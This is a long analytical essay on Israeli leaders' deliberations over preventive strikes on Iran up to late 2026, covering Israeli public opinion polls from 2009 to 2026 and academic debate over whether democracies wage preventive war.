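Netanyahu said there was "no confrontation" with Zamir, and his office called the CNN report fake news. Katz called reports of a disagreement "completely baseless and false" and said that Israel had not planned a pre-emptive attack before the election. The army said it acted solely on "security, professional, substantive, and nonpartisan considerations". The Jerusalem Post's *IDF sidesteps claims Eyal Zamir blocked Netanyahu's Iran move over political concerns* points out that the army did not deny that Zamir had blocked an operation.

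Channel 12 gave a different account on 6 November, after the election. It reported that Netanyahu had planned an operation with Roman Gofman, his former military secretary, who had replaced Barnea as head of Mossad, and that Washington stopped it after an Israeli operative "acted rashly" and the Americans found out by accident. The Times of Israel notes that the channel gave no sources and was reporting under military censorship. Netanyahu's office replied that an attack before the election had not been on the agenda, which does not rule out an operation short of an attack.

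Later in November, four people told The Washington Post that Netanyahu had wanted Mossad to act without Zamir's knowledge, but that Zamir and others heard about it first. The Jerusalem Post independently confirmed this, though its sources had earlier denied that Gofman supported an operation over the objections of Zamir and Trump. The evidence for Netanyahu's part in the plan is therefore stronger than the evidence for Gofman's.

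### Who stopped Netanyahu

Almost everything known about what happened in October comes from anonymous sources. The Financial Times cited three, The New York Times six, CNN three and The Washington Post four, but some may be the same people talking to several reporters. Many were defense officials, who had an interest in presenting Zamir as the man who saved the election. The censor also blocked the details outsiders would need to judge how dangerous the operation was.

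It is still fairly safe to conclude that Netanyahu wanted a strike before the election and that Zamir opposed the timing. Israeli, American and British news organizations all reported Netanyahu's position, and CNN's sources included American officials. Netanyahu's and Zamir's motives are much less certain. Sources close to Mossad told The Jerusalem Post that Gofman feared losing the chance of a joint attack with the United States, while Zamir feared that a strike during the campaign would look illegitimate and that Netanyahu would use it against his rivals. Netanyahu could have shared Gofman's view without thinking of votes.

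The accounts disagree about who stopped the plans, partly because they describe different ones. Trump seems to have been decisive in stopping the large attack of 10 October, for which the army was ready. Zamir had more influence over the smaller operation, because he only had to delay it for a few days until Israelis had voted. He could not have delayed an operation by Mossad alone in this way, but that plan apparently failed because other people learned of it. Bergman writes that on the evening of 25 October people who knew of the plans were phoning leading opposition politicians to warn them.

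None of the accounts describes a minister, a judge or the Knesset stopping a strike. A prime minister who needed neither American help nor the army would have faced only the risk of a leak.

### The chemical weapons claim

Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority on 27 October, but he kept pressing for an attack, increasingly because of chemical rather than nuclear weapons. On 3 November, the day of the American midterms, The New York Times reported that Israel had warned Washington that Iran was considering using chemical weapons. Israeli officials said that Iran was rapidly developing the means to mount them on missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran may use chemical weapons, Israel warns US, but officials doubt intelligence*.

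Some American officials took the intelligence seriously, while others suspected that Netanyahu was trying to draw Trump back into the war, according to Ynet's *Israel warns US that Iran may use chemical weapons against regional adversaries* (2026). Gulf governments, within easy reach of Iran's missiles, also had doubts.

The next morning a senior Israeli defense official said that Iran had no chemical capability that threatened Israel "at this point" (Yehoshua, 2026, *Iran has no chemical capability threatening Israel, defense official says*). Trump told the Financial Times that he had no immediate plan to attack.

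About a week later Gofman presented the intelligence to senior officials in Washington. According to i24NEWS's *Can Netanyahu order a strike on Iran before Eisenkot forms a government?* (2026), some of them compared it to the flawed 2002 American intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

On 24 November Katz weakened the case further by telling reporters that Israel had known about the chemical program for some time and that Iran could not yet hit Israel with such weapons. He said the army was preparing for possible action with the Americans but that Trump would make the final decision. Avigdor Lieberman, a former defense minister who now chaired the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, had seen the intelligence too. He called Katz's statements serious but saw no justification for Israel to attack alone in the near future. Eisenkot, a former chief of staff, had also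 attended a briefing and saw no threat that could not wait for a new government.

The Begin Doctrine covers a chemical weapons program more clearly than a plan to overthrow a government, although Israel had not attacked Iraq's chemical weapons factories. Even if the claim about Iran turns out to be true, a weapon that Israel had watched for some time and that could not yet reach Israel was a poor reason to attack in the few weeks before Netanyahu might lose office.

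### Eisenkot's mandate and Katz's charge

On 8 November President Isaac Herzog asked Eisenkot, the leader of the Yashar party, to form a government within 28 days. Three days later Eisenkot wrote to Netanyahu, now a caretaker prime minister, asking him to avoid "dangerous moves that can wait until a new government" took office. He warned that using force without a direct and immediate threat could have "devastating consequences for Israeli democracy", according to Al-Monitor's *Eisenkot meets Netanyahu in bid to avoid Iran strikes* (2026).

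Netanyahu replied that discussing such matters in public was irresponsible and that he had coordinated every decision fully with the defense establishment. Eisenkot asked why, then, Netanyahu had refused him an operational briefing and delayed convening the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee. The two men met for a security briefing on 12 November.

Netanyahu kept lobbying Washington and, at the end of November, reportedly offered to have Israel strike alone. A regional security official told the Associated Press at the time that Israel had been "a step away" from attacking. America's allies in the region had been working constantly to prevent a strike, and European officials had joined them because they feared higher energy prices in winter. These sources came from governments that opposed a strike and may have exaggerated how close it was. Netanyahu's office again called the reports fake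 news. But on 29 November Trump told Axios on the record that one of his reasons for waiting was that "you have to find out who the government is" in Israel first.

The day before, Netanyahu had offered to serve under Eisenkot in a unity government and take over from him later. Eisenkot instead signed agreements with Lieberman's party and the left-wing Democrats. On 6 December he announced that he had formed a government, which would also rely on Arab parties.

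Katz accused Eisenkot the next day of hurrying "solely to preclude the possibility of a joint Israeli-American strike on Iran". Katz said that he and the heads of the defense establishment had briefed Eisenkot on 4 December about the dangers, and that Herzog had urged him to wait and offered him more time. In Katz's view, Eisenkot feared that Arab members of the Knesset would abandon his government after a strike. Yashar called this a lie, according to i24NEWS's *DM Katz claims Eisenkot announced a new government* (2026). The party said that Eisenkot had told both Netanyahu and Trump he would support a joint operation, in "full agreement" with the security agencies. Herzog also denied Katz's account, according to The Yeshiva World's *IRAN STRIKE DISPUTE*.

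Katz has a point about the Arab parties, whose members would find it hard to keep supporting a government that went to war with Iran. The rest of his charge is weak. Trump wanted to know who would govern Israel before he attacked, so Eisenkot was removing an obstacle to a joint strike by forming a government quickly. Katz had also said less than two weeks earlier that the chemical threat was not imminent. His statement is more useful as evidence, because it is one of the few times a minister has said publicly that an attack before the change of government was a real possibility.

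Eisenkot's position is more consistent than Katz made it sound. Eisenkot had opposed restarting the war during the transition, and The Jerusalem Post did not expect him ever to order a strike without the Americans. Neither point rules out a joint attack by a government with a majority. He and Netanyahu disagree more about how urgent an attack is, whether Israel could act alone and who should give the order than about whether Israel may attack Iran.

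As of 7 December the Knesset had not voted on Eisenkot's government. i24NEWS did not expect a vote before 10 December, because Eisenkot was still negotiating with United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party. Until the vote, Netanyahu could legally take Israel to war if his ministers agreed.

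## Holocaust memory and Israeli opinion on attacking Iran

Netanyahu has long invoked the Holocaust, as well as centrifuge counts, in arguing for an attack on Iran. In November 2006, as leader of the opposition, he told a conference of American Jews in Los Angeles that it was 1938 and Iran was Germany. In March 2012, before the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC in Washington, he held up copies of 1944 letters in which the World Jewish Congress asked the US War Department to bomb Auschwitz and the department refused. When he announced the attack of 13 June 2025, he said that the Jewish state refused to be the victim of a nuclear Holocaust.

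The comparison contains two claims: that an enemy who talks about destroying the Jews means it, and that nobody else will stop him, so Israel must be ready to act alone. Netanyahu explicitly draws the second lesson from the Holocaust, according to Al Arabiya. Israelis have been much readier to accept the first claim than the second.

### Begin's appeal to his ministers

Begin had lost his parents and a brother to the Nazis. Moshe Nissim, his justice minister, wrote that Begin kept the six million dead in mind throughout the discussions of Iraq's reactor. Begin told the cabinet that the raid would save thousands of Israeli children from "the Butcher of Baghdad". According to Avner's account in The Jerusalem Post, Begin told the American ambassador on the night of the attack that Saddam's weapons were meant "to destroy our nation, our country, our existence".

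Nissim supported the raid and admired Begin, but there is little reason to doubt him on this. His testimony is good evidence of what Begin said and probably of what moved him, but much weaker evidence of what moved the other ministers. If the usual tally is right, six of them voted against the raid in October 1980 despite Begin's appeals. Yigael Yadin, the most prominent minister to switch to supporting the raid, did so because of a shipment of fuel rods.

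### Whether Iran threatens Israel's existence

The best-known objection to Netanyahu's language came from his own defense minister, Ehud Barak, who told an Israeli newspaper in September 2009 that he did not consider Iran an existential threat, because Israel was strong enough to deter it. Efraim Halevy, who ran Mossad from 1998 to 2002, said in 2011 that Israel could not be destroyed and that the growing extremism of some ultra-Orthodox Jews worried him more than Iran's president did. Meir Dagan told American television in 2012 that Iran's leaders were rational, though not quite in the Israeli sense. If he was right, the analogy with Hitler is wrong on its most important point, because Israel could deter Iran's leaders by threatening to retaliate.

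The three were arguing about whether an Iranian bomb would be a grave danger that Israel could manage or the probable end of the country. None of them thought it would be harmless, and Dagan had spent eight years trying to prevent one.

Jonathan Leslie's *Fear and Insecurity* traces how Israeli politicians, above all Netanyahu, recast Iran from one danger among several into a threat to national survival. Scholars call this process securitization. A leader describes a problem as a threat to survival, the audience accepts the description, and measures that would otherwise seem extreme become acceptable.

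Polls support only part of this account. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israeli Attitudes Toward Iran*, a collection of survey results, lists three polls from 2006 and 2007 in which between 66 and 82 percent of respondents called a nuclear-armed Iran an existential threat. In three more polls from 2012 and 2013, the figure was between 74 and 77 percent. Most Israelis therefore already held this belief before Netanyahu returned to office in 2009, and his speeches over the next four years did not noticeably strengthen it. Leslie could reply that politicians had been preparing the ground since the 1990s. Iran's president had also been predicting Israel's disappearance, which helped persuade Israelis of the threat.

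The theory is weaker on the extreme measures. In 2012, about three-quarters of Israelis called an Iranian bomb an existential threat, but most polls found that fewer than a third wanted Israel to attack alone. At least four in ten must therefore have seen an existential threat and still not wanted Israel to attack alone.

They may also have meant less by "existential" than Netanyahu did. In a 2009 poll for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute at Tel Aviv University, only 21 percent of Jewish respondents expected Iran to try to destroy Israel with nuclear weapons, according to The Muslim Observer's *Poll*. Eighty percent expected no change in their own lives if Iran acquired nuclear weapons.

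### What the memory can and can't explain

Holocaust memory does not explain who favored a strike, because opponents felt it no less than supporters did. Shimon Peres, who begged Begin to call off the 1981 strike, had lost his grandfather when the Nazis burned the Jews of his town in their synagogue. Dagan, who became the most effective opponent of bombing Iran, kept in his office a photograph of his own grandfather kneeling before German soldiers shortly before they killed him. Barak rejected descriptions of Iran as an existential threat but still pressed for an attack.

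Holocaust memory explains the timing of attacks no better, because it was always present. Israel's first targets were German rocket engineers, less than twenty years after World War II, and Ben-Gurion still stopped the campaign against them when it endangered Israel's arms supply.

Holocaust memory may explain how much leaders think is at stake, and therefore how small a risk they will tolerate. Suppose an attack on Iran would lead to 500 Israeli deaths, roughly the figure Barak gave in public. If an Iranian nuclear attack would kill 200,000 people, the strike saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than 1 in 400. If a nuclear attack would kill all seven million or so Jews in Israel, the threshold falls to 1 in 14,000. No intelligence service can distinguish a risk that small from no risk, so a leader who reasons this way can accept everything the analysts say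 about Iran's intentions and still want to attack.

But the same reasoning applies to the risk that an attack will backfire. If bombing makes the enemy slightly more determined to build a bomb, as it may have done in Iraq, the huge stakes are a reason not to bomb. Dagan and Peres could therefore draw on the memory of the Holocaust to oppose an attack. In a February 2012 poll by the American political scientist Shibley Telhami, 30 percent of Israelis said that a strike would have no effect on Iran's program or would speed it up.

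The Hamas attack of October 2023 offers another test, because it revived memories of the Holocaust for many people. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Israelis Divided on How to Handle the Iran Nuclear Program* (2025) reports that 57 percent of Jewish Israelis saw a basis for comparing that day with the Holocaust. Yet Jewish support for attacking Iran's nuclear sites even without American backing had not risen. It was 52 percent in the same survey, compared with 58 percent in 2021 and 55 percent in 2022.

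### The polls from 2009 to 2026

Pollsters have rarely repeated the same wording when asking about attacking Iran, so the table gives a short version of each question. The largest share of the surveys comes from the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), which also ran the Peace Index with Tel Aviv University. Most of the figures are in Jewish Virtual Library's collection. For the earliest rows, The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli Jews favor outpost evacuation* covers the INSS poll, and Taipei Times (2009) covers the one in Haaretz, an Israeli newspaper. The row for June 2012 comes from Hebrew University's *Joint Israeli Palestinian Poll* (2012), and the last row comes from i24NEWS's *Israeli public divided on preemptive Iran strike, trust in government remains low* (2026). The numbers are percentages in favor, and a dash means the sources give no figure.

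| Date | Pollster and sample | What respondents favored | Jews | Arabs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | INSS, 616 Jews | A strike if Israel finds that Iran has obtained nuclear weapons | 59 | – | – |
| May 2009 | Haaretz, Jews only | A strike on Iran's nuclear facilities | 66 | – | – |
| 22–26 February 2012 | Telhami, 500 adults | A strike even without US support | 22 | – | 19 |
| 22–26 February 2012 | Telhami, same survey | A strike only with US support | 43 | – | 42 |
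| 28–29 February 2012 | Peace Index, 600 adults | A strike by Israel alone | – | – | 31 |
| 28–29 February 2012 | Peace Index, same survey | A joint strike with the US | – | 47 | 62 |
| June 2012 | Hebrew University | A strike by Israel alone | – | – | 19 |
| June 2012 | Hebrew University, same survey | A joint strike with the US | – | – | 51 |
| 7–8 August 2012 | Peace Index, 516 Jews | A strike by Israel alone | 27 | – | – |
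| November–December 2021 | IDI | A strike even without US consent | 58 | 18 | 51 |
| September 2022 | IDI | A strike even without US consent | 55 | 17 | 49 |
| 21–24 April 2025 | IDI, 600 in Hebrew, 149 in Arabic | A strike even without US backing | 52 | 9 | 45 |
| 15–17 June 2025 | IDI, 594 Jews, 143 Arabs | The decision to attack Iran | 82 | 11 | 70 |
| 22 June 2025 | INSS | The attack on Iran | 88 | 16 | 73 |
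| 25–29 January 2026 | IDI | Joining an American attack from the outset | 48 | 25 | 44 |
| 23 February–1 March 2026 | IDI, 608 in Hebrew, 157 in Arabic | Joining an American attack from the outset | 53 | 29 | 49 |
| 2–3 March 2026 | IDI, 500 in Hebrew, 99 in Arabic | The joint attack on Iran | 93 | 26 | 82 |
| 9–11 March 2026 | IDI, 502 in Hebrew, 101 in Arabic | The joint attack on Iran | 92 | 25 | 81 |
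| 22–26 March 2026 | IDI, 604 in Hebrew, 152 in Arabic | Continuing the operation | over 75 | 19 | 68 |
| 9–10 April 2026 | Agam Institute and Hebrew University | The war, in hindsight | – | – | 37 |
| July 2026 | Poll reported by i24NEWS | A new "preemptive" strike | – | – | 42 |

The figures for Arab citizens of Israel are the least precise. Arabs are about a fifth of the country's citizens, and Arab samples of 100 to 150 people have a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. But the gap between Jews and Arabs is far larger than that in nearly every survey that reports both.

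The two polls from 2009 look more hawkish than any from 2012, partly because of their wording. INSS asked about striking an Iran that already had nuclear weapons, and offered only diplomacy as an alternative. In the Haaretz poll, three-quarters of those who favored a strike, or half of all Israeli Jews, said they would still favor it if Washington objected. Jewish Virtual Library seems to list the 75 percent as support among everyone polled, which would overstate support by half.

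Headlines could be more misleading than the poll questions. A March 2012 survey for the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, a think tank run by an associate of Netanyahu's, found that 60 percent agreed that only military action could stop Iran's program. Globes reported this under the headline *60% of Israelis support attack on Iran*, but people who believe only force would work may still oppose an attack because they think its consequences would be too severe.

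### Why American support mattered so much

The Peace Index of February 2012 gives the clearest comparison because the same people answered both questions on the same days. Support was 31 percent for an Israeli strike and 62 percent for a joint one. Telhami used a single question with three possible answers, and 61 percent chose one of the two that allowed a strike with American support. In these surveys, about a third of Israelis opposed any strike.

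The two polls differ on a strike by Israel alone, which 31 percent supported in one and 19 percent in the other. +972 Magazine's *Polls* attributes the gap to the question format, since Telhami's respondents had to choose between acting alone and waiting for the Americans. Format made a large difference in his follow-up survey later that year. According to USIP's *Israeli Support Wanes for Iran Strike*, 41 percent of Jews supported an Israeli attack when asked yes or no, but only 18 percent chose to attack without American support when given three options.

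In Telhami's *Israeli Public Opinion Survey* (2012), only 15 percent of Israelis expected the United States to punish Israel for attacking Iran against its advice, while 27 percent thought it would join the war on Israel's side. In the Jerusalem Center's survey, 63 percent thought the home front would suffer equally from Iran's missiles whether Israel or the United States attacked.

The most likely reason is that they doubted a strike by Israel alone would work. In August 2012, only 36 percent of Israeli Jews thought such a strike had a good chance of seriously delaying Iran's program, while about three-quarters thought a joint strike did, according to +972 Magazine's *Poll*. Leon Panetta had made a similar point to Barak.

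In 2018–19, Israeli Jews still preferred attacking Iran in coordination with the United States to attacking alone. When INSS asked them how Israel should respond if Iran renewed its nuclear activity, 49 percent chose an attack coordinated with Washington and 10 percent an attack without coordination. This preference had weakened considerably by mid-June 2025, when Israeli aircraft were already over Iran. Asked a question much like Telhami's, 54 percent of Jews supported striking the nuclear sites even without American support, 40 percent wanted American support, and only 4 percent preferred diplomacy.

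### Support before a war and during one

Seven weeks before the June 2025 war, 35 percent of Israeli Jews opposed attacking Iran without American backing. The Israel Democracy Institute's *“Rising Lion” Survey* (2025) found that once the war began, about 92 percent of Jews supported the attack, including 10 percent who thought the timing was wrong, and 3 percent opposed it. Among Arabs, 65 percent opposed it.

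Some of this jump comes from the change of question. In April IDI had asked about attacking without American support, and in June it asked about an attack that was under way and going well. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Flash Survey* (2025) includes a question closer to the April one, on whether it had been right to attack without a firm American commitment to take part. About two-thirds of the public said yes. That is well above the 52 percent of Jews and 45 percent of all Israelis who in April had favored attacking without American backing, but the rise is much smaller than in the headline figures.

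The jump in 2026 has the same problem. Israel Democracy Institute's *Public Opinion Pre-War and in Week One of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026), named after Israel's operation in that war, puts Jewish support at 53 percent just before the attack and 93 percent just after. But the first question assumed that the United States was going to attack Iran anyway, and asked whether Israel should join in or respond only if Iran attacked it. The 41 percent who preferred to wait may have been perfectly happy for the Americans to bomb Iran. (The earlier survey also ran until 1 March, the day after the war began, so a few people may have answered with the bombing already under way.)

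Even in wartime, the answer options in a poll affected how much support it measured. The *Israeli Society Index* (2026) from JPPI, a Jerusalem policy institute, asked in March whether the decision to strike again was right and allowed the answer "too early". It found 85 percent support among Jews and 48 percent on the Jewish left. IDI, which did not offer that answer, found 76 percent support on the left.

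Support among Arab citizens barely changed in either war. In late February 2026, 29 percent supported joining an American attack, and 26 percent supported the actual attack. They lived under the same missiles as Jews, but only 15 percent felt protected from them, compared with 74 percent of Jews. Being under fire therefore can't by itself explain why Jewish Israelis rallied. Trust in the people running the war probably explains more, since 74 percent of Jews but only 16 percent of Arabs trusted Netanyahu to manage it.

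### How the support faded in 2026

The June 2025 war ended after twelve days, before support could fall much. Within about a week of the ceasefire, 60 percent of Israeli Jews thought Israel had achieved most or all of its goals. The 2026 war lasted long enough for pollsters to track changes in opinion.

Total support among Jews stayed above 90 percent for two weeks, but it became less enthusiastic. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Most Jewish Israelis Think PM Netanyahu's Motivation in the War is Security* (2026) reports that the share of Jews who strongly supported the operation fell from 74 percent at the start of March to 68 percent and then 50 percent late in the month. The last figure comes from a question about continuing the war, so it is not quite comparable. INSS asked nearly the same question three times in March, and the share of Jews who wanted to fight until Iran's government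 collapsed also fell, from 74 percent to 64 and then 54.

In early April, just after a ceasefire, pollsters from the Agam Institute and the Hebrew University asked Israelis whether, in hindsight, they would have supported the war. Thirty-seven percent said yes, 34 percent said no, and the rest were unsure.

Few of them had turned against force itself. In an INSS poll from the same days, 70 percent of Jews opposed the ceasefire and 81 percent expected Israel to have to resume the war within a year. They were disappointed by the war's results. Most Jews thought it had done little or no damage to Iran's nuclear program, and by the summer only 15 percent of Israelis thought Israel had won, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Only 15% of Israelis believe Israel won war with Iran, survey finds*. J-Wire's *The U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reports a survey in which 92 percent said Iran had won, but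 this result deserves little weight because it is so far from INSS's figures, in which 43 percent saw no decisive outcome.

By late July, 42 percent of Israelis favored another strike and 46 percent opposed it. A few weeks later, Netanyahu began pressing for an attack ahead of the October election.

### Whether leaders needed the public

Netanyahu and Barak tried hard to shape opinion before 2012 and failed. The Forward's *Israelis Fear Iran, But Don't Want Solo Strike*, by an Israeli pollster, argues that months of "feverish rhetoric" did not shift opinion, since support for a strike by Israel alone stayed between 19 and 31 percent. That range leaves out a poll from April 2012. Hoffman, in *Jpost poll*, reports 72 percent support for an American-led strike if sanctions and talks failed, and slightly more support than opposition for Israel striking alone (45 percent to 40, according to Jewish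 Virtual Library). The conclusion still holds, because no pollster who repeated a question that year found support rising.

The public seems to have listened to the service chiefs instead. In August 2012, when the chiefs reportedly opposed an attack, 57 percent of Jewish Israelis said they relied more on the chiefs' judgment, and 28 percent said they relied more on Netanyahu and Barak's. In June 2025 and March 2026 the chiefs backed the war, and Jewish Israelis supported it overwhelmingly. In July 2026, when the chief of staff saw no imminent threat, Jewish Israelis were divided. Three episodes can't prove that the public follows its generals, especially since success and American help also varied. But if the public does follow them, that would explain why a prime minister might want a reluctant chief of staff to keep quiet.

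Public opinion may have made it easier for ministers to say no to attacking Iran in 2011 and 2012, although no one cites a poll in any of the accounts of those meetings. In the cases where Israel did attack, leaders could largely ignore what the public thought beforehand. Begin and Olmert kept their plans secret, so there was no public opinion on them to follow. Netanyahu's officials were saying by March 2025 that they would strike by June, and in April IDI found the country almost evenly divided. In 2026 Israelis could see a war coming. When pollsters asked about it in January, fewer than half wanted Israel to join from the outset, but Netanyahu was already urging Trump to attack.

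A prime minister can reasonably expect most Jewish Israelis to support an attack once it has begun, but he can't count on getting credit for it. In April 2026, 92 percent of Jews gave the army one of the top two grades for its conduct of the war, while 38 percent gave the government one of those grades. In March, most Jews had believed that Netanyahu acted mainly for security reasons, but in the political center more people thought his motives were personal and political.

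By the election campaign, suspicion had spread to other operations. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Israeli Voice Index* (2026), 34 percent of respondents thought the government had carried out an attack in Syria near the Turkish border mainly with the election in mind. Voters could punish a government for a war they had come to regret, but only at an election long after the decision, when they were also judging everything else it had done. In the same survey, just 18 percent said a party's position on foreign affairs and security would influence their vote most, the same share as for the economy and the cost of living.

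Many Israelis don't object to secrecy. In November 2011, when newspapers were full of talk about bombing Iran, Haaretz asked whether the public should be discussing an attack. Thirty-nine percent said the discussion was important, and 51 percent said it was harmful.

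## Whether democracies wage preventive war, with Israel as the test

Israeli prime ministers have ordered preventive strikes without the public's knowledge or with the public divided. According to a well-known theory, democratic politics should have stopped them. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. In his account, declining authoritarian states had often fought a rising rival, while democracies had accommodated the rival, found allies or built up their own forces.

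### Why democracies might hold back

Citizens bear the taxes, conscription and deaths that come with a war, and in a preventive war they do so to avert a danger that may never come. A leader who starts one also can't prove afterward that waiting would have been worse, and so has little hope of a reward at the next election. In *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War*, Silverstone (2003) sets out this part of Schweller's argument but objects that people dislike the burdens of any war, so the argument doesn't show that preventive war is a special case.

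Schweller's moral argument is that citizens of a free country would be repelled by killing large numbers of soldiers "on the mere assumption that future safety requires it". President Harry Truman similarly called preventive war "the weapon of dictators", and in 1950 he dismissed the head of the Air War College for publicly favoring one.

The last obstacle is institutional, because a legislature can block a leader who wants to attack. The American diplomat George Kennan added that preventive war needs secrecy and quick decisions, which are hard to achieve when many people in different branches of government take part.

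Israel's institutions are much less of an obstacle to preventive war. A few ministers can approve an attack in secret, and the Knesset may hear of it only afterward. The moral argument doesn't fit Israel well either. The ministers and service chiefs who opposed strikes in 1980 and 2010 argued mainly about consequences and legal authority, not about whether prevention was wrong. Other democracies objected on principle in 1981. The American ambassador to the United Nations, Jeane Kirkpatrick, compared the raid on Iraq to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to The National Interest's *Preventive Wars*.

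Schweller knew that Israel was an awkward case. He cited work on its 1956 Sinai campaign, the 1981 raid and the preventive side of its 1982 war in Lebanon. He also noted that Israel was heavily armed, with military spending averaging 49.8 percent of the national budget from 1966 to 1975, and that the ancient Israelites under King David had waged two preventive wars. But he counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which excludes the 1981 raid because it killed 11 people, and he applied his argument to strong opponents rather than weak ones. Each of these limits is defensible, but together they make it very hard for any Israeli action to count as evidence against his argument.

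### Sinai and Iraq

The Sinai campaign is the hardest Israeli case for Schweller to exclude, because it was a full-scale invasion of a larger neighbor. Levy and Gochal (2001) made it their test in *Democracy and Preventive War*. In September 1955 Egypt agreed to buy a large quantity of arms from Czechoslovakia, and 13 months later Israel attacked. Levy wrote in a later commentary that Israeli leaders had more reason to strike because they thought another war was inevitable and had failed to get arms from France or the United States. He doesn't think this motive was enough to cause the war without other conditions. Britain and France, for example, had their own quarrel with Egypt over the Suez Canal and joined the attack.

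Historians disagree about how much the arms deal mattered. The Israeli historian Mordechai Bar-On's account, reviewed in Middle East Quarterly, puts it at the center. *The domestic sources of Israel’s decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) describes a "war coalition" of Ben-Gurion, his party's bosses and the army, each with its own reasons for wanting war. Laron, in *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win*, found Czechoslovak and Soviet reports that the Egyptian army was struggling to absorb the new weapons. The danger may therefore have been less immediate than Israelis feared, though they could still have acted on that fear.

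If the domestic explanation is right, the Sinai campaign is weaker evidence of preventive war. But that explanation does not support Schweller's argument, because it would mean domestic politics pushed a democracy toward war.

Levy (2008), in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, argued that the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars is too strong, but he finds it plausible that they are less likely to do so than other states. Elected leaders suffer the political damage of a war at once, but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. But he also cites psychological research suggesting that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which would make a gamble on war more attractive to a leader who expects only decline.

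Begin's behavior in 1981 suggests that elections can also have the opposite effect. He hurried because he expected a successor to do nothing. A leader who cares enough about the danger, and doesn't trust the other party to deal with it, may attack sooner because an election is coming.

The United States has also considered preventive attacks fairly often, although they are supposedly unthinkable there. John F. Kennedy considered one on China, and William Perry, a former secretary of defense, said that in 1994 American officials "were prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's nuclear program. In *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007), the historian Marc Trachtenberg concluded that people think in terms of preventive war after reaching "a certain political judgment" about the conflict and whether they can manage it, not automatically when power shifts.

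Silverstone wrote a month before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. By then 77 percent of the Senate and 69 percent of the House had voted to authorize the war. Those who voted against it most often said that Iraq posed no imminent threat, so some members did share Schweller's moral objection, but they were a minority made up almost entirely of liberals. Most supporters linked Iraq to future terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction, though they admitted that the threat was hard to prove.

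### When governments attack nuclear programs

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied when governments attack nuclear facilities in countries that don't yet have nuclear weapons. They collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a government did so or seriously considered it. Their statistical tests showed that such cases were more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the countries' foreign policy interests diverged. Fear of retaliation or of foreign condemnation seemed to make little difference.

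Fox and colleagues (2020) reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. If there were no real link, chance would produce an estimate that strong about once in 200 tries. The rerun confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the judgments about which plans were "serious".

The finding about autocracy concerns the target's type of government, while Schweller's claim concerns the attacker's. Fuhrmann writes that every country without nuclear weapons that suffered such an attack was a non-democracy, even though four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, had built a bomb or considered it. He suggests that other governments worry more about what an autocrat might do with a bomb.

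The list of attackers gives Schweller little support. Apart from attacks during wars already under way, Fuhrmann lists four, all by democracies: Israel's raids of 1981 and 2007, an American missile attack on Iraq in 1993, and an American and British bombing campaign there in 1998. None was a war by Schweller's definition, but they show that democracies do not avoid limited attacks of this kind. The Soviet Union, an autocracy, considered attacking nuclear sites in South Africa and China but attacked neither country's sites.

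Individual cases make the finding about retaliation and condemnation hard to accept in full. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. India never attacked, partly because officials feared "the international community would condemn us". George W. Bush wrote that bombing Syria's reactor without warning "would create severe blowback". Such fears may matter after a government has made serious plans to attack. Those plans already count as cases in the data, so the statistics could easily miss the effect.

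### Whether the leader's beliefs decide it

Whitlark (2021), in *All Options on the Table*, argues that the leader matters more than the institutions. In her theory, leaders take office with settled beliefs about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and whether their country could deter a nuclear-armed enemy. Only those who think the spread makes the world less stable will consider a preventive attack. In an earlier article she compared Kennedy, who feared a Chinese bomb and asked for military options, with his successor, Lyndon Johnson, who was less alarmed and let China test one.

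In *Article Review 91*, Volpe (2018) calls that article's theory a major contribution but raises several problems. Kennedy had already ordered studies of an attack on China, so Johnson had no need to ask for them. A committee Johnson set up after the Chinese test did examine the use of force. Volpe also doubts that many American leaders have been relaxed about the spread of nuclear weapons. If few have been, such optimism can't explain why attacks are so rare.

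Whitlark's article also lists George W. Bush, in the case of Syria, among the presidents who did not consider force. That is hard to reconcile with the 2007 debate, in which his vice president argued for an American strike and Bush concluded that the mission would be militarily simple.

Begin's decision to strike Iraq fits the theory well. He thought that Saddam would use a nuclear bomb and that Israel could not rely on deterring him. But Begin was still prime minister in 1982, when, according to Fuhrmann, India was seeking a joint operation with Israel against Pakistan's nuclear site at Kahuta. Israel did not attack Pakistan. Begin's general views on nuclear weapons can't explain both outcomes, but his view of each enemy might, since Pakistan had never fought a war with Israel.

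Olmert is a harder case because he faced two programs at once. In December 2006 he said publicly that he could not rule out an attack on Iran, according to Salon's *Can Israel make peace* (2012). He was in no hurry to order one, but he decided almost immediately that Syria's reactor had to be eliminated. Olmert's beliefs may have made him willing to consider force in both cases, but he probably used it only in Syria because a single reactor was a much easier target.

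Whitlark's Israeli cases do not include Netanyahu, whose record supports half of her argument. In January 2010, Middle East Forum reports, he warned at Israel's Holocaust museum of "new calls for the extermination of the Jewish State". Unlike Olmert, he pressed for an attack on Iran almost as soon as he took office, so the change of leader mattered. But he held much the same beliefs in 2012, when Israel did not attack, and in 2025, when it did. BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* says that during his first years back in office the military and intelligence services prevailed, and he chose not to bring an attack to the government for a decision. That is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats institutions as secondary.

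### The episodes side by side

The table includes the periods when Israel planned or discussed an attack but held back. Fuhrmann's account of the plans against Pakistan does not give the views of Israeli officers or the US government, so those cells have dashes. The polls used different questions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

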